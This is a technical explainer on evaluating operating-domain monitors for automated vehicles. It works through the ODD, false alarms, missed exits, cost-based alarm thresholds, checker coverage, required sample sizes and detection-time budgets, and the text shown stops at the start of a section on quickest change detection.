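# Evaluating runtime operating-domain monitors for automated vehicles: false alarms, missed exits and availability

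## What an operating-domain monitor decides

An automated vehicle can drive itself only under the conditions its engineers designed it for. They specify these conditions in the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD), which covers road types, speeds, weather, light and traffic. An operating-domain monitor is an on-board function that judges, while the vehicle drives, whether it is still inside its ODD. If the monitor judges that the vehicle is outside, it raises an alarm and a fallback starts. A person in the vehicle takes the wheel, a remote assistant helps, or the vehicle slows down or stops itself.

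A monitor can fail by raising no alarm when the car is in conditions the car cannot handle, or by raising alarms in conditions the car can handle. False alarms make the car less useful if it keeps pulling over unnecessarily. Engineers can usually reduce one kind of failure by moving a threshold, but this increases the other. A fair evaluation therefore has to count both, which requires the difficult step of deciding when the vehicle left its domain.

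### One car in thickening rain

In an invented example, a car drives itself along a motorway at 100 km/h, and its specification permits rain of up to 10 millimeters an hour. Drizzle starts at 2 millimeters an hour and increases to 15 over ten minutes. Once the rain exceeds 10 millimeters an hour, the car has left its ODD under the written rule.

The car does not necessarily drive worse at that point. On old, rutted asphalt, standing water may hide the lane markings from the cameras at 7 millimeters. On a new surface that drains well, the car may stay in its lane without trouble at 14. The system's reliable domain is the set of conditions in which it performs acceptably, which is smaller than the ODD on the old asphalt and larger on the new. Engineers can look up the ODD in a document, but they have to test the car to learn its reliable domain, and no amount of testing covers all of it.

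Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, distinguishes the operational domain, the whole physical setting in which vehicles move, from the operational design domain (ODD), the part of that setting for which engineers designed a particular system. He also distinguishes the ODD from its specification, the list of statements that describes it. His example specification has three statements: motorways only, no pedestrians, and at most 60 km/h. Each statement compares an attribute with a permitted value and is true or false at a given time and place. Under this scheme, an exit is the first moment one of the statements becomes false.

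A rainfall limit of "ten millimeters an hour" does not specify whether the rain is measured at a weather station five kilometers away or on the windshield, or whether the rate is averaged over a minute or an hour. BSI's *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*, a British guide to writing such specifications, has detailed examples of how to describe rainfall in space and time. Attributes also interact. The rainfall at which the car fails depends on its speed, so the true boundary is a curve in rain and speed, and separate limits on each do not follow it.

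Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, consider such interactions almost impossible for experts to write down beforehand, so they build the domain from recorded operating points. Each recorded point *i* gives any new point *x* a degree of membership α<sub>i</sub>(*x*) between 0 and 1, which fades with distance. They combine these as α(*x*) = 1 − ∏(1 − α<sub>i</sub>(*x*)) and count *x* as inside if α(*x*) reaches a threshold. They set the threshold using held-back recorded points and a budget for how many good points the domain may wrongly exclude. How close the result comes to the reliable domain depends on whether the records include every condition the car has met or only those in which it did well.

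### What can follow an alarm

The usefulness of an alarm in the rain depends on who can act on it. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the field's standard vocabulary, defines levels of automation by the roles of the person and the system in driving and fallback. At Level 3, conditional automation, the system does all the driving while a person stays ready to take over. At Level 4, the system must reach a lower-risk state without relying on a driver, and the vehicle may have nobody aboard.

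In a Level 3 car, an alarm usually triggers a handover request, which tells the person to take over. *Level of Driving Automation*, a guide by the law firm Simmons Wavelength, lists what that person must respond to: requests to intervene, and failures in the vehicle's own systems that affect the driving. Heavy rain is neither, so the list, read literally, gives the person no duty to notice an exit that the monitor has missed. Many people would take the wheel anyway, but a safety case should not rely on that.

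A driverless car has no such person, so it may call a remote assistant or carry out a minimal-risk maneuver (MRM), an automatic maneuver that usually ends in a stop. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) avoids the phrase "safe condition" for the end of the maneuver, since a stopped vehicle may still pose more risk than society accepts. In the example, the car might stop in its lane just past a crest, with trucks coming up behind through the spray. That is still dangerous, though it may well be safer than driving on blind.

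The response can also be partial. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes research in which the monitor detects an approaching limit and the vehicle switches to restricted driving before its performance becomes unsafe. The car in the rain could slow from 100 to 60 km/h. Since the boundary depends on speed, this may put the car back inside its reliable domain, and the trip continues but takes some minutes longer.

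### Right and wrong alarms

If everyone agrees on the moment of exit, four outcomes are possible. When the rain passes the limit, an alarm raised in time is a correct alarm, and the absence of any alarm is a missed exit. An alarm at 6 millimeters, when the car could have driven on safely, is a false alarm. No alarm in the drizzle is a correct silence. Because most driving consists of correct silences, a monitor that never raises an alarm would have a very high overall share of correct judgments, which makes that share nearly worthless as a score.

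An alarm that looks correct in a log can still be a failure on the road if it comes too late. For example, the monitor may report heavy rain only after the lane markings have been invisible for several seconds, when the person has no time left to put down a phone and understand the scene. Such an alarm belongs with the missed exits, but an evaluator who checks only whether an alarm occurred will count it as a success.

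In the other case, the alarm is correct and timely but the response fails. The driverless car calls a remote assistant whose only view of the road comes from the same rain-obscured cameras, or it starts an MRM and never reaches a stop. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2025), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, examine this problem for driverless trucks that run between logistics hubs. Their general template for the safety argument claims that the truck reads the conditions correctly and correctly classifies an exit as an exit. They add a third claim, that a classified exit actually leads to the maneuver, and consider its absence a flaw in the template. They also measure the parts separately, using the rate of missed snowfall for reading the weather and the share of triggered maneuvers that end in a minimal-risk condition for the response. A truck could do well on the first measure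 and poorly on the second, and a single combined score would hide which part to repair.

### Three meanings of "exit"

All four outcomes depend on a reference truth, a record of when the vehicle was actually outside its domain. Researchers use at least three. The first is the written specification, where an exit happens when conditions violate it. The second is the training data for the neural networks that driving systems depend on, where an exit happens when the input differs from that data (it is "out of distribution"). The third is the model's own performance, where an exit happens when the network gets the answer wrong.

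Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) define "out of model scope" in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. If *f*(*x*) is the network's answer to input *x* and Ω(*x*) is the true answer, the model's scope is the set of inputs for which *f*(*x*) = Ω(*x*), and all other inputs are out of scope. Replacing the network changes the scope even if the road and the training data stay the same.

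The specification for the trucks in Loba and colleagues' example excludes heavy snowfall, so light snow is allowed. In a hypothetical case, a truck drives well in light snow even though its training data contain no snow. The table compares this case with two others, also hypothetical.

| Situation | Against the specification | Against the training data | Against the model's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
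| Light snow, absent from the training data; the vehicle drives well | inside | outside | inside |
| Rain just over the limit, common in the training data; the vehicle drives well | outside | inside | inside |
| Permitted, familiar rain; the network misses a gray trailer in the spray | inside | inside | outside |

An alarm is correct where the table entry is "outside" and false where it is "inside". If the truck meets twenty stretches of light snow and its monitor raises an alarm on every one, the same twenty alarms are all correct when scored against the training data and all false when scored against either of the other truths.

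Guérin and colleagues showed that a monitor can detect unfamiliar images perfectly and still miss some of the network's errors. They simulated such a monitor, using their knowledge of which dataset each image came from, and measured how many of the network's errors it caught. Unfamiliar images that show kinds of object the network never learned should be the easiest case, because the network cannot classify them correctly. Even there, the simulated monitor caught less than 93% of all errors in the median experiment, because the network also made errors on familiar images. When the unfamiliar images were brightened, blurred or pixelated, it missed more errors and also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly. The ranking of real monitors also changed with the scoring target, and one method that stood out for catching errors did not stand out for detecting unfamiliar images.

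They conclude that evaluators should use the model's errors, which seems the right choice between the last two ground truths because there is no natural point at which inputs become unfamiliar. In one of their examples, a network classifies 94% of the original images correctly, 80% at a brightness factor of 2 and 38% at a factor of 4, but it isn't clear at which factor the images stop resembling the training data. Rain also thickens gradually.

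The error standard also has problems when applied to a vehicle. Someone has to label the true answer, which nobody can do during the drive. One wrong answer from one network is also not by itself a hazard. A camera network may lose the lane for a fraction of a second while the map and other sensors keep the car on course, and a network that gets every image right does not help if the brakes cannot hold the car on a wet road. An evaluator would most like to know whether continued driving could cause harm, and each of the three truths is only a proxy for that. A car can also detect that rain is approaching the specified limit, but when the exit is defined as an error, it has already happened by the time anyone could detect it.

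### What monitors observe

The same three ideas are also used to name kinds of monitor, which can cause confusion. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) divides monitors into ODD monitors, out-of-distribution monitors and out-of-model-scope monitors. The paper covers a network that finds the runway in camera images as an aircraft lands, so the division applies to cars only by analogy. It sorts monitors by the signals they use and does not determine the ground truth for scoring them, so an evaluator can score a simple rain-sensor rule against the model's errors.

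ODD monitors check conditions against rules. For a landing aircraft, the conditions are position and attitude. For a car, they can include road classification, weather data, lane quality and sensor diagnostics, according to EVKX's undated web guide, *Operational Design Domain*. Such rules are easy to inspect and verify, but they depend on accurate inputs, and a regional weather feed may miss a cloudburst over the next two kilometers. Cameras can supply some of the missing information. In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) tried using general-purpose image-and-text models as "ODD sensors", instructing them to distinguish light, moderate and heavy precipitation. Their own collection of 2,320 images covers 232 kinds of road and weather feature. Each image has only one label, so the collection can show what a model misses but not how often it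 reports something that is not there.

Out-of-distribution monitors compare the input with the training data before the network processes it. Dario and colleagues measured four properties of each image (brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges) and rejected images with extreme values. A similar monitor in a car would probably detect spray heavy enough to wash out the contrast. Out-of-model-scope monitors check the network's internal activations or outputs for signs of a mistake, such as an object that vanishes between one frame and the next. They could also check the output of the planner, the software that chooses the path and speed. A planned path that jumps from side to side on a straight road suggests an upstream fault, in any weather.

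Dario and colleagues' diagram places the training distribution inside the ODD, because engineers are supposed to collect data that match the specification, so the case in the second row of the table above cannot occur in it. However, only 7,868 of their 12,212 original training images (about 64%) lay inside the written ODD, and they removed the rest before training. Terminology also varies. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) defines an input as out of model scope when the network's internal representation lacks the features on which its answers normally rely. By that definition, an input can be out of scope even if the network happens to answer correctly, which Guérin and colleagues' definition rules out.

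The choice of signals also limits what engineers can measure afterwards. According to *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022), they can measure how often a detector that learns what is normal from examples raises false alarms, because they have plenty of normal data. But they cannot put an absolute figure on its missed exits, because they have no representative sample of everything abnormal. A location rule is easier to quantify. If half of all out-of-scope driving consists of driving outside Germany, and the car detects that 99% of the time, the rule catches 0.5 × 0.99 = 49.5% of out-of-scope driving. Both inputs are assumptions made for the example, and the rule cannot detect exits inside Germany, such as those caused by heavy rain.

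## Calculating what error rates mean on the road

A passenger cannot work out from the 99% detection rate assumed for the location rule how often the car will stop unnecessarily. That depends on how many decisions the monitor makes per hour and how often the car leaves its domain.

### From decisions to alarms per hour

Suppose a monitor makes one decision a second and the car leaves its domain once in 100 hours. The monitor catches 99% of exits and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the decisions it makes inside the domain. In 100 hours it makes 360,000 decisions, so it raises 360 false alarms, or 3.6 an hour. Over the same 100 hours it raises 0.99 true alarms on average, so about one alarm in 365 is true.

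Better detection would barely change this, because even if a monitor caught every exit, only one in 361 of its alarms would be true. The share of alarms that are true is λ*d* / (λ*d* + *rf*), where λ is the number of exits an hour, *d* the share of exits that the monitor catches, *r* the number of decisions an hour and *f* the share of decisions that are false alarms. When exits are rare, *rf* is by far the larger term, so engineers gain most by reducing *f*. The table still uses one exit per 100 hours and 99% detection.

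| False alarms per decision | False alarms per hour | True alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 180 | 1 in about 18,000 |
| 0.1% | 3.6 | 1 in about 365 |
| 0.01% | 0.36 | 1 in about 37 |
| 0.000275% | 0.0099 | 1 in 2 |

The first row uses a threshold common in detection benchmarks, at which the monitor wrongly rejects 5% of normal inputs. On the road this would mean a false alarm every twenty seconds. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, also aimed for 5% when they tested monitors for simulated robot arms, but they measured it over whole task attempts. A car's monitor that raised one false alarm on 5% of half-hour trips would average 0.1 an hour. The two rates differ by a factor of 1,800, so a false-alarm rate means little unless the evaluator states its unit.

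Test data also usually contain far more hazards than real driving does. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) presents RiskMonitor, which predicts whether a car's planned path will bring it too close to another road user. Hazards made up 50.4% of the samples in a simulated test set and 8.1% in a set of recorded drives. When RiskMonitor was set to catch 70% of hazards, about 90% of its alarms were correct on the simulated set but only 37% on the recorded drives. Those figures imply false-alarm rates of about 8% and 10%, so most of the drop comes from the rarer hazards. If a monitor caught 70% of exits with an 8% false-alarm rate, and one decision in 360,000 involved an exit, about one alarm in 40,000 would be correct.

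### Neighboring frames are not independent

Camera frames a second apart show almost the same scene, so if low sun on wet asphalt triggers a false alarm, it will probably trigger another a second later. Suppose the false alarms in the first example come in runs of ten seconds. The monitor is still wrong on 0.1% of its decisions, or for 3.6 seconds in each hour, but a run occurs only about every 2.8 hours. If each run causes one stop, the car makes 0.36 needless stops an hour instead of 3.6.

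The runs also cluster in particular places and conditions, which an hourly average doesn't show. A car that drives west every evening may stop several times on one trip, while another car in the same fleet never does.

For missed exits, dependence between frames makes the problem worse. A monitor that misses spray because its sensor cannot distinguish spray from a gray road will keep missing it for as long as the spray lasts. If frames were independent, a monitor that missed an exit in 1% of frames would miss it in two consecutive frames only once in 10,000 times, and it would detect practically every exit within seconds. The 99% in the example therefore has to be a share of exits, which evaluators cannot derive from a share of frames.

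The RiskMonitor team dealt with this by scoring events, merging consecutive alarms into one event and calling it false if no hazard occurred during it or in the next three seconds. They also resampled whole scenes to compute confidence intervals, because thousands of frames from 150 scenes contain much less information than thousands of independent frames. At one false event every two minutes, the better of their two monitors missed roughly half of the hazardous episodes.

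A low false-alarm percentage is hard to interpret without a count of separate alarms. *LSRE* (2025) tested a detector of risky traffic situations on 30 minutes of normal simulated driving. The detector raised false alarms on 8.29% of frames. Smoothing the alarm over time reduced this to 0.98%, which *LSRE* describes as stable enough for practical use. That is about 18 seconds of alarm, which could be one long alarm or eighteen short ones. If each alarm stopped the car, eighteen would make the system unusable. Smoothing filters also take time to react, which delays true alarms.

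### How sure the monitor should be before it raises an alarm

Engineers can derive the alarm threshold from the costs of the two kinds of error. Let *p* be the probability, given everything the sensors show, that the car has left its domain. Let C<sub>false</sub> be the cost of a false alarm and C<sub>miss</sub> the cost of a missed exit. An alarm is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) C<sub>false</sub>. Silence has an expected cost of *p* C<sub>miss</sub>. The alarm is the cheaper choice when *p* C<sub>miss</sub> > (1 − *p*) C<sub>false</sub>, which rearranges to

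*p* > C<sub>false</sub> / (C<sub>false</sub> + C<sub>miss</sub>).

If a missed exit is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the monitor should raise an alarm whenever the probability of an exit is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. In the first example, one alarm in 365 is true, or about 0.27%, so the monitor's alarms exceed this threshold on average. But alarms that only just cross the monitor's own threshold are less likely to be true than the average alarm, so engineers should check whether those borderline alarms also exceed 0.1%.

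The formula leaves out the cost of a correct alarm, which also causes a stop or a handover. To include it, engineers can replace C<sub>miss</sub> with the cost of a missed exit minus the cost of one that the fallback handles. If the fallback does not work, the difference is zero, the threshold rises to 1 and no alarm is worth raising.

The probability *p* also has to be correct for real driving, and a network's confidence score usually isn't. In the first example, the monitor is 990 times as likely to raise an alarm at an exit as at an ordinary moment (0.99 divided by 0.001). If engineers trained and tested it on equal numbers of exits and ordinary moments, 99.9% of its alarms would be correct. On the road, an exit begins in one second out of 360,000, so the odds that an alarm is correct are 990 to 360,000, a probability of about 0.27%. If engineers apply the cost threshold to the 99.9% figure,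 the monitor will raise far too many alarms.

The manufacturer or operator decides how to weigh false alarms against missed exits, but most of the consequences fall on other people. The passenger loses time, the driver behind risks running into a stopped car, and a pedestrian bears much of the risk of a missed exit. A company that pays for remote assistants and idle vehicles has a reason to weigh false alarms heavily. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, ask evaluators to write down how each decision of the monitored system affects safety and the mission. They point out that evaluators rarely state such assumptions, and that studies of image classifiers usually assume every wrong answer is equally harmful. A regulator can dispute a written weighting more easily than one implied by an alarm threshold.

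The relative harm of missed exits and false alarms depends on the road. A car has about eleven times as much kinetic energy at 100 km/h as at 30 km/h, so a missed exit is worse at the higher speed, but a needless stop is also worse on a motorway than on a quiet street. Suppose that on the street a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a missed exit does 1,000, which gives a stopping threshold of about 0.1%. If a missed exit on the motorway does 10,000 units of harm and a needless stop does 50, the threshold rises to about 0.5%, so the monitor should require stronger evidence before stopping the car, even though a missed exit is more harmful there. If the fallback on the motorway only slows the car, a false alarm might do 2 units of harm, and the threshold for slowing would be about 0.02%. It makes sense to give each response its own threshold, so that the car slows on weak evidence and stops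 only on stronger evidence.

### How many needless stops a monitor can afford

A monitor makes driving safer overall only if it prevents more crashes than its needless stops cause. Suppose the car leaves its domain 0.01 times an hour and the monitor detects 90% of these exits. Without an alarm, an exit leads to a crash with probability 0.01, and with an alarm the probability falls to 0.001. Each needless stop carries a crash risk of 0.0001. These numbers are illustrative.

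The monitor prevents 0.01 × 0.9 × (0.01 − 0.001) = 0.000081 crashes an hour. With *N* needless stops an hour it causes 0.0001 × *N*. The two are equal at *N* = 0.81. In general, if *q*<sub>0</sub> and *q*<sub>1</sub> are the crash probabilities after an exit without and with an alarm, and *s* is the crash risk of a needless stop, the break-even is

*N*\* = λ*d* (*q*<sub>0</sub> − *q*<sub>1</sub>) / *s*.

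Guerin and Ferreira's team define three measures that separate these effects. Safety gain is the hazard the monitor removes from the system, residual hazard is the hazard that remains, and availability cost is the useful operation the system loses. Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the hazard of the system without a monitor, which in this example is 100 crashes per million hours.

| Needless stops per hour | Safety gain (crashes per million hours) | Residual hazard (crashes per million hours) |
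|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 45 | 55 |
| 0.81 | 0 | 100 |
| 3.6 | −279 | 379 |

If every false alarm in the first example led to its own stop, the car would crash almost four times as often with the monitor as without it. If the false alarms instead came in ten-second runs, the same monitor would prevent nearly half of the crashes. Even a perfect monitor with a perfect fallback could prevent no more than the 100 crashes, so it would increase crashes overall if it caused more than one needless stop an hour.

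The break-even rate is sensitive to its inputs. If exits are ten times rarer, it falls to 0.081 needless stops an hour. If the car slows down instead of stopping, and slowing down is a tenth as risky, it rises to 8.1 needless slowdowns an hour. The calculation also counts every crash equally. If the prevented crashes would have killed people and the needless stops mostly cause dented bumpers, evaluators should weight crashes by severity, which raises the break-even rate. Availability may impose a stricter limit than safety. At 0.5 needless stops an hour, the monitor still improves safety overall, but about 22% of half-hour trips would include at least one needless stop.

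Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues did the same kind of calculation for robot arms, where an alarm makes the robot abandon its attempt, reset and start again. An alarm on an attempt that would fail saves the remaining time, and a false alarm wastes a reset and a second attempt. With one of their two control policies, 13.7% of attempts failed. The monitor flagged 87.9% of the failures, on average at step 133 of 220. They counted a typical successful attempt as a tenth of a reset. At those values, the monitor would help only if it raised false alarms on fewer than 1.01% of successful attempts. They had set its threshold for a false-alarm rate of 5%, and the rate on new data was 7.25%, so the robot did better without the monitor. A rule that used no sensors and stopped every attempt at step 168 also did better than the monitor, but no better than using no monitor.

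The robot's tight limit on false alarms does not apply to cars. Every failure in these simulations was a timeout in which nothing broke, so a missed failure only wasted time. A missed exit on the road can kill someone, which justifies many more false alarms. The choice of response to an alarm probably matters for cars too. Replacing the robot's reset with a short scripted recovery cut the monitors' excess cost by a factor of 3.1 to 13.4, with no change to the monitors themselves.

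### Why the detection rate changes with the driver

The break-even uses a detection rate of 90%, but a monitor's detection rate depends on what it has to detect. Popov and Strigini (2010) showed this in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software* for software in which one component does the work and a second, the checker, looks for its errors. The checker's coverage is the probability that it flags a failure, given that the first component has failed. Coverage is an average over the failures that actually happen, so it depends on which failures the first component produces and is undefined until that component is specified.

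In a car, the driving model is the first component and the monitor is the checker. Suppose the monitor catches 95% of the hazards the driving model creates in heavy rain and 30% of those it creates in low sun. Engineers then retrain the driving model without changing the monitor, and the driving model gets much better in rain and slightly worse in low sun.

| Per million kilometers | Old driving model | New driving model |
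|---|---|---|
| Hazards in heavy rain | 80 | 10 |
| Hazards in low sun | 20 | 30 |
| All hazards | 100 | 40 |
| Monitor's coverage | 82% | 46% |
| Hazards the monitor misses | 18 | 21.5 |

The new model creates 60% fewer hazards, yet the monitor misses more hazards than before. An engineer who kept the old coverage figure would expect 7.2 missed hazards instead of 21.5. If the new model had stayed as good as the old one in low sun, the monitor would miss 14.5, a much smaller improvement than the old figure predicts. Popov and Strigini conclude that a change to the first component is certain to help only if it removes some failures and adds none.

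They also found an error in a common way of calculating coverage. Suppose a car spends 90% of its hours in dry weather, where the monitor catches 99% of hazards, and 10% in rain, where it catches 60%. Weighted by hours, average coverage is 95.1%. But if nine out of ten hazards arise in rain, the monitor catches only 63.9% of them. If θ(*x*) is the probability that the first component fails in condition *x*, and *C*(*x*) is the checker's coverage there, the probability of an undetected failure is P(failure) × (1 − average *C*) − cov(θ, *C*). When the checker is weakest where failures are most common, the covariance is negative and the true probability is higher than the product alone. The covariance can also be positive, so the product is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

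Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, observed the effect in simulated driving. They saved five versions of a neural network while training it to drive, and paired each with the same monitor, which used laser measurements of the surroundings to trigger emergency braking. Each version drove 2,400 scenarios until it crashed or arrived, and they then replayed each run with the monitor active. In the lightest traffic, the second version crashed 0.50 times per kilometer without the monitor, and the last version 0.29 times. But the monitor's coverage was 76% for the second version and only 57% for the last, so both crashed about 0.12 times per kilometer with the monitor.

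With twice as many vehicles on the road, the last version crashed 26% less often than the second when both ran without the monitor, but 18% more often when both ran with it. Averaged over all traffic levels, the monitored car's crash rate rose from 0.154 to 0.174 per kilometer. Reusing the second version's coverage would have given a prediction of 0.107, which is 39% too low.

The simulated car was immature and crashed every few kilometers, so these numbers do not transfer to real vehicles. The researchers regard them as proof that the problem can occur, and make no claim about how common it is. They also let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before a crash they had already recorded, so a needless stop could never cause a crash. The monitor made every version safer under this setup, but might not have if its false alarms could have caused crashes.

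How far this applies to an operating-domain monitor depends on what counts as an exit. If the written specification defines exits, a rain sensor catches the same share of them whichever model is driving, but the harm its alarms prevent changes. Suppose a new driving model copes better with heavy rain, and the crash probability after an exit without an alarm falls from 0.01 to 0.005. The break-even then drops from 0.81 needless stops an hour to 0.36. A monitor that causes 0.5 needless stops an hour would make the vehicle safer with the old model but more dangerous with the new one. If an exit means an error by the driving model, the detection rate also changes, as in Terrosi and colleagues' experiment.

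### How many exits an evaluator has to observe

Suppose engineers want to show that their monitor misses at most 1% of exits. If the true miss rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no miss in *n* independent exits is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. When no miss has been seen, the 95% upper confidence limit is the value of *p* at which this probability is 5%, so (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. The engineers therefore need about 300 independent exits without a miss to show a miss rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence.

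Thirty exits without a miss support only a claim that the miss rate is below about 10%. Supporting a claim of below 1% takes about 300 exits without a miss, or about 470 if the monitor misses one. At one exit per 100 hours, 300 exits take 30,000 hours of driving, which a hundred cars could cover in a month at ten hours a day each.

This is much easier than proving safety from crash counts. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) point out in *Monitoring of Perception Systems* that such a proof could take billions of miles of driving, which engineers would have to repeat after every software update. Monitors also need retesting after updates, because their coverage may change with the driving model. A company that updates its software every month would have to use the whole fleet's driving just to keep one figure current.

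The 300 exits also have to be independent. If a hundred cars drive through the same storm, that is closer to one exit than to a hundred. This limits how precisely engineers could estimate the missed-snowfall rate that Loba and colleagues would track in service, because trucks on one route may meet only a few separate snowfalls in a winter. Engineers also have to find the exits without the monitor's help, because they will never see a miss if they look only at drives in which it raised an alarm. They need a separate rain gauge, for example, or people who review randomly chosen stretches of driving without alarms.

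Engineers can create exits on purpose, with sprinklers on a test track or in simulation. Popov and Strigini examined the equivalent practice in software testing, where testers insert faults to estimate a checker's coverage, the share of faults it finds. They consider the estimate trustworthy if the test makes faults more frequent without changing their mix, as when testers expose a computer to stronger radiation of the same kind it will be exposed to in use. If the mix changes, the true coverage could in principle be anything between 0 and 1. Three hundred staged exits under sprinklers support a claim about sprinkler rain, but engineers would need a further argument to extend it to spray from trucks at night.

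The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. If the monitor raises none in *T* hours, the upper limit on the rate is about 3/*T* an hour, so about 3.7 hours without a false alarm would support a rate below 0.81 an hour. Many tests are shorter than that. The recorded drives in the RiskMonitor tests lasted 50 minutes in total, so even with no false alarms the upper limit would have been about 3.6 an hour.

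*Gating Before Commitment* (2026) reports 0.341 false triggers a minute for a monitor that anticipates diverging intentions in traffic. That figure is based on two triggers in 5.86 minutes of normal driving, or about 20 an hour, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.5 to 74. On eight minutes of highway recordings from another dataset, the same monitor raised 7.5 false triggers a minute, or 450 an hour. The comparison is rough because the tests sampled the drives at different rates, but part of the increase occurred because the monitor's lane-finding software relied on a yellow center line, which the recorded highways did not have.

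## Calculating how early an alarm must come

A monitor could meet every target for missed exits and false alarms and still raise its alarms too late. At 130 km/h a car covers 36 meters a second, and the fallback takes time. To judge whether an alarm came early enough, an evaluator has to add up the delays, work out how far the car travels during them, and compare that with the distance it had left.

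### The terms of the time budget

The time budget runs from the first moment at which the system could know of an exit to the moment at which the fallback must be complete. The sensors use up some of it in recording the condition, and the monitor's software uses some in processing the data. The monitor may then wait for further frames to confirm what it found, and the vehicle's software has to choose a response. The rest is left for the fallback. A detection is timely if

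*t*<sub>sense</sub> + *t*<sub>infer</sub> + *t*<sub>confirm</sub> + *t*<sub>decide</sub> + *t*<sub>fallback</sub> ≤ *T*,

where *T* is the length of the budget. If the sum is larger, the exit counts as missed.

Confirmation can easily take longer than computation. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes a simulated car that approaches a stopped vehicle at 90 to 100 km/h while the rain in its camera images grows heavier than any in its training data. The faster of two detectors needed about 2 milliseconds per frame. Depending on its settings, it raised its alarm on average 12 to 21 frames after the rain exceeded the training range, or 0.6 to 1.0 seconds at 20 frames a second. The car started roughly 100 meters from the obstacle and covered about 26 meters in one second.

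In its most thorough setting, the slower detector took 75 milliseconds per frame. Frames arrived every 50 milliseconds, so it would have fallen further behind with each one, although the paper describes its run times as short enough for live use. The researchers also ended each run at the alarm, so their results give the delay but do not show whether the car could still have stopped.

### A motorway and a city street

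A car that brakes takes longer to reach the hazard, so distances are easier to add up than times. If *v* is the speed, *t*<sub>d</sub> the detection delay (the first four terms together), *t*<sub>h</sub> the time for a handover and *a* the braking rate, the car needs

*v* *t*<sub>d</sub> + *v* *t*<sub>h</sub> + *v*² / (2*a*)

meters between the point where it could first know of the exit and the hazard. The table assumes a detection delay of 2 seconds, a handover of 10 seconds and braking at 4 m/s².

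| | 130 km/h | 40 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 72 m | 22 m |
| Handover | 361 m | 111 m |
| Braking to a stop | 163 m | 15 m |
| Total | 596 m | 149 m |
| Total without the handover | 235 m | 38 m |

The ten seconds allowed for takeover is a round figure. Measured takeover times vary from person to person, and some regulations set a legal minimum. The assumed braking rate is close to the highest advisable. Vreeswijk, Khastgir and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation aspects of Distributed ODD attribute Value Awareness*, a report for European road authorities, recommend braking at less than 0.4 g (3.9 m/s²) in a minimal risk maneuver, because harder braking risks a rear-end crash. At a gentler 2 m/s², the motorway car would need 326 meters for braking alone.

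Suppose the car's sensors can recognize a fog bank 250 meters ahead. On the city street, the car has room for the whole sequence, including the handover, as long as no building blocks the view. On the motorway, the handover needs far more than 250 meters, and an immediate stop leaves only 15 meters to spare. With 250 meters of warning, this car could complete a handover before the hazard only at speeds below about 63 km/h. Fog and heavy rain can cause the exit and also shorten the sensors' range, which reduces the warning. If the car can see only 100 meters, even an immediate stop before the hazard is possible only below about 77 km/h.

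Evaluators often report the average delay, which does not show how many alarms came in time. With 250 meters of warning at 130 km/h, a car can stop in time if the detection delay is at most 2.4 seconds. A monitor that always takes 2 seconds would be in time at every exit. A monitor that takes 1 second at nine exits out of ten and 11 seconds at the tenth has the same average, but it is too late at a tenth of the exits. A more useful figure is the share of exits at which the delay was short enough for the car's speed.

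### Exits the car has to know about in advance

If a motorway handover needs 596 meters and the sensors cover 250, the warning has to come from a source other than the sensors. Vreeswijk and colleagues classify exits by whether the system can plan for them and whether their location is fixed. Tunnels and motorway ends have fixed locations, so the car can find them on its map many kilometers ahead. Roadworks move but usually follow a schedule that road authorities can publish. Dense fog has no fixed location, and the system cannot plan for it unless a roadside weather station reports it before the sensors detect it.

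The report describes how a shorter warning leaves fewer possible responses. Before the trip, an operator can choose another route, delay departure or send a vehicle that can handle the conditions. During the trip, the car can divert or repeatedly tell the person how many minutes remain before they must drive. A remote assistant can direct a driverless car to a parking area. With only a few seconds of warning, the car may only be able to stop.

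Advance information also goes out of date between updates. If a weather station sends one report a minute, a car at 130 km/h travels 2.2 km between reports. A fog bank that forms just after one report would not appear until the next, so to leave room for a handover the reports should cover at least the next 2.8 km of road. Vreeswijk and colleagues estimate that visibility changes significantly in about a minute, and they ask for updates more often than that.

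Some exits will always come without warning, such as when cargo falls off a truck, a stone cracks a sensor housing, or a cloudburst starts directly overhead. In these cases the car must be able to stop immediately within its sensor range, which limits how fast it should drive beforehand.

A monitor can also gain time by predicting, but it will then sometimes act on wrong predictions. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) varied how many steps ahead a monitor looked. With one or two steps it reacted too late, and the paper recommends four. In fault-free runs, the false rejection rate rose from 1% with one step to 8% with four and 11% with six, then fell to 2% with eight. The reported success rates are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests about six runs per setting, so the drop at eight may be chance.

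### Why fewer false alarms cost more delay

Statisticians studied the same problem on production lines, where an inspector wants to notice quickly that a machine has gone out of adjustment without stopping it unnecessarily. They call it quickest change detection. The readings follow one distribution until some unknown moment and another afterwards, and a rule must signal the change soon after it happens.

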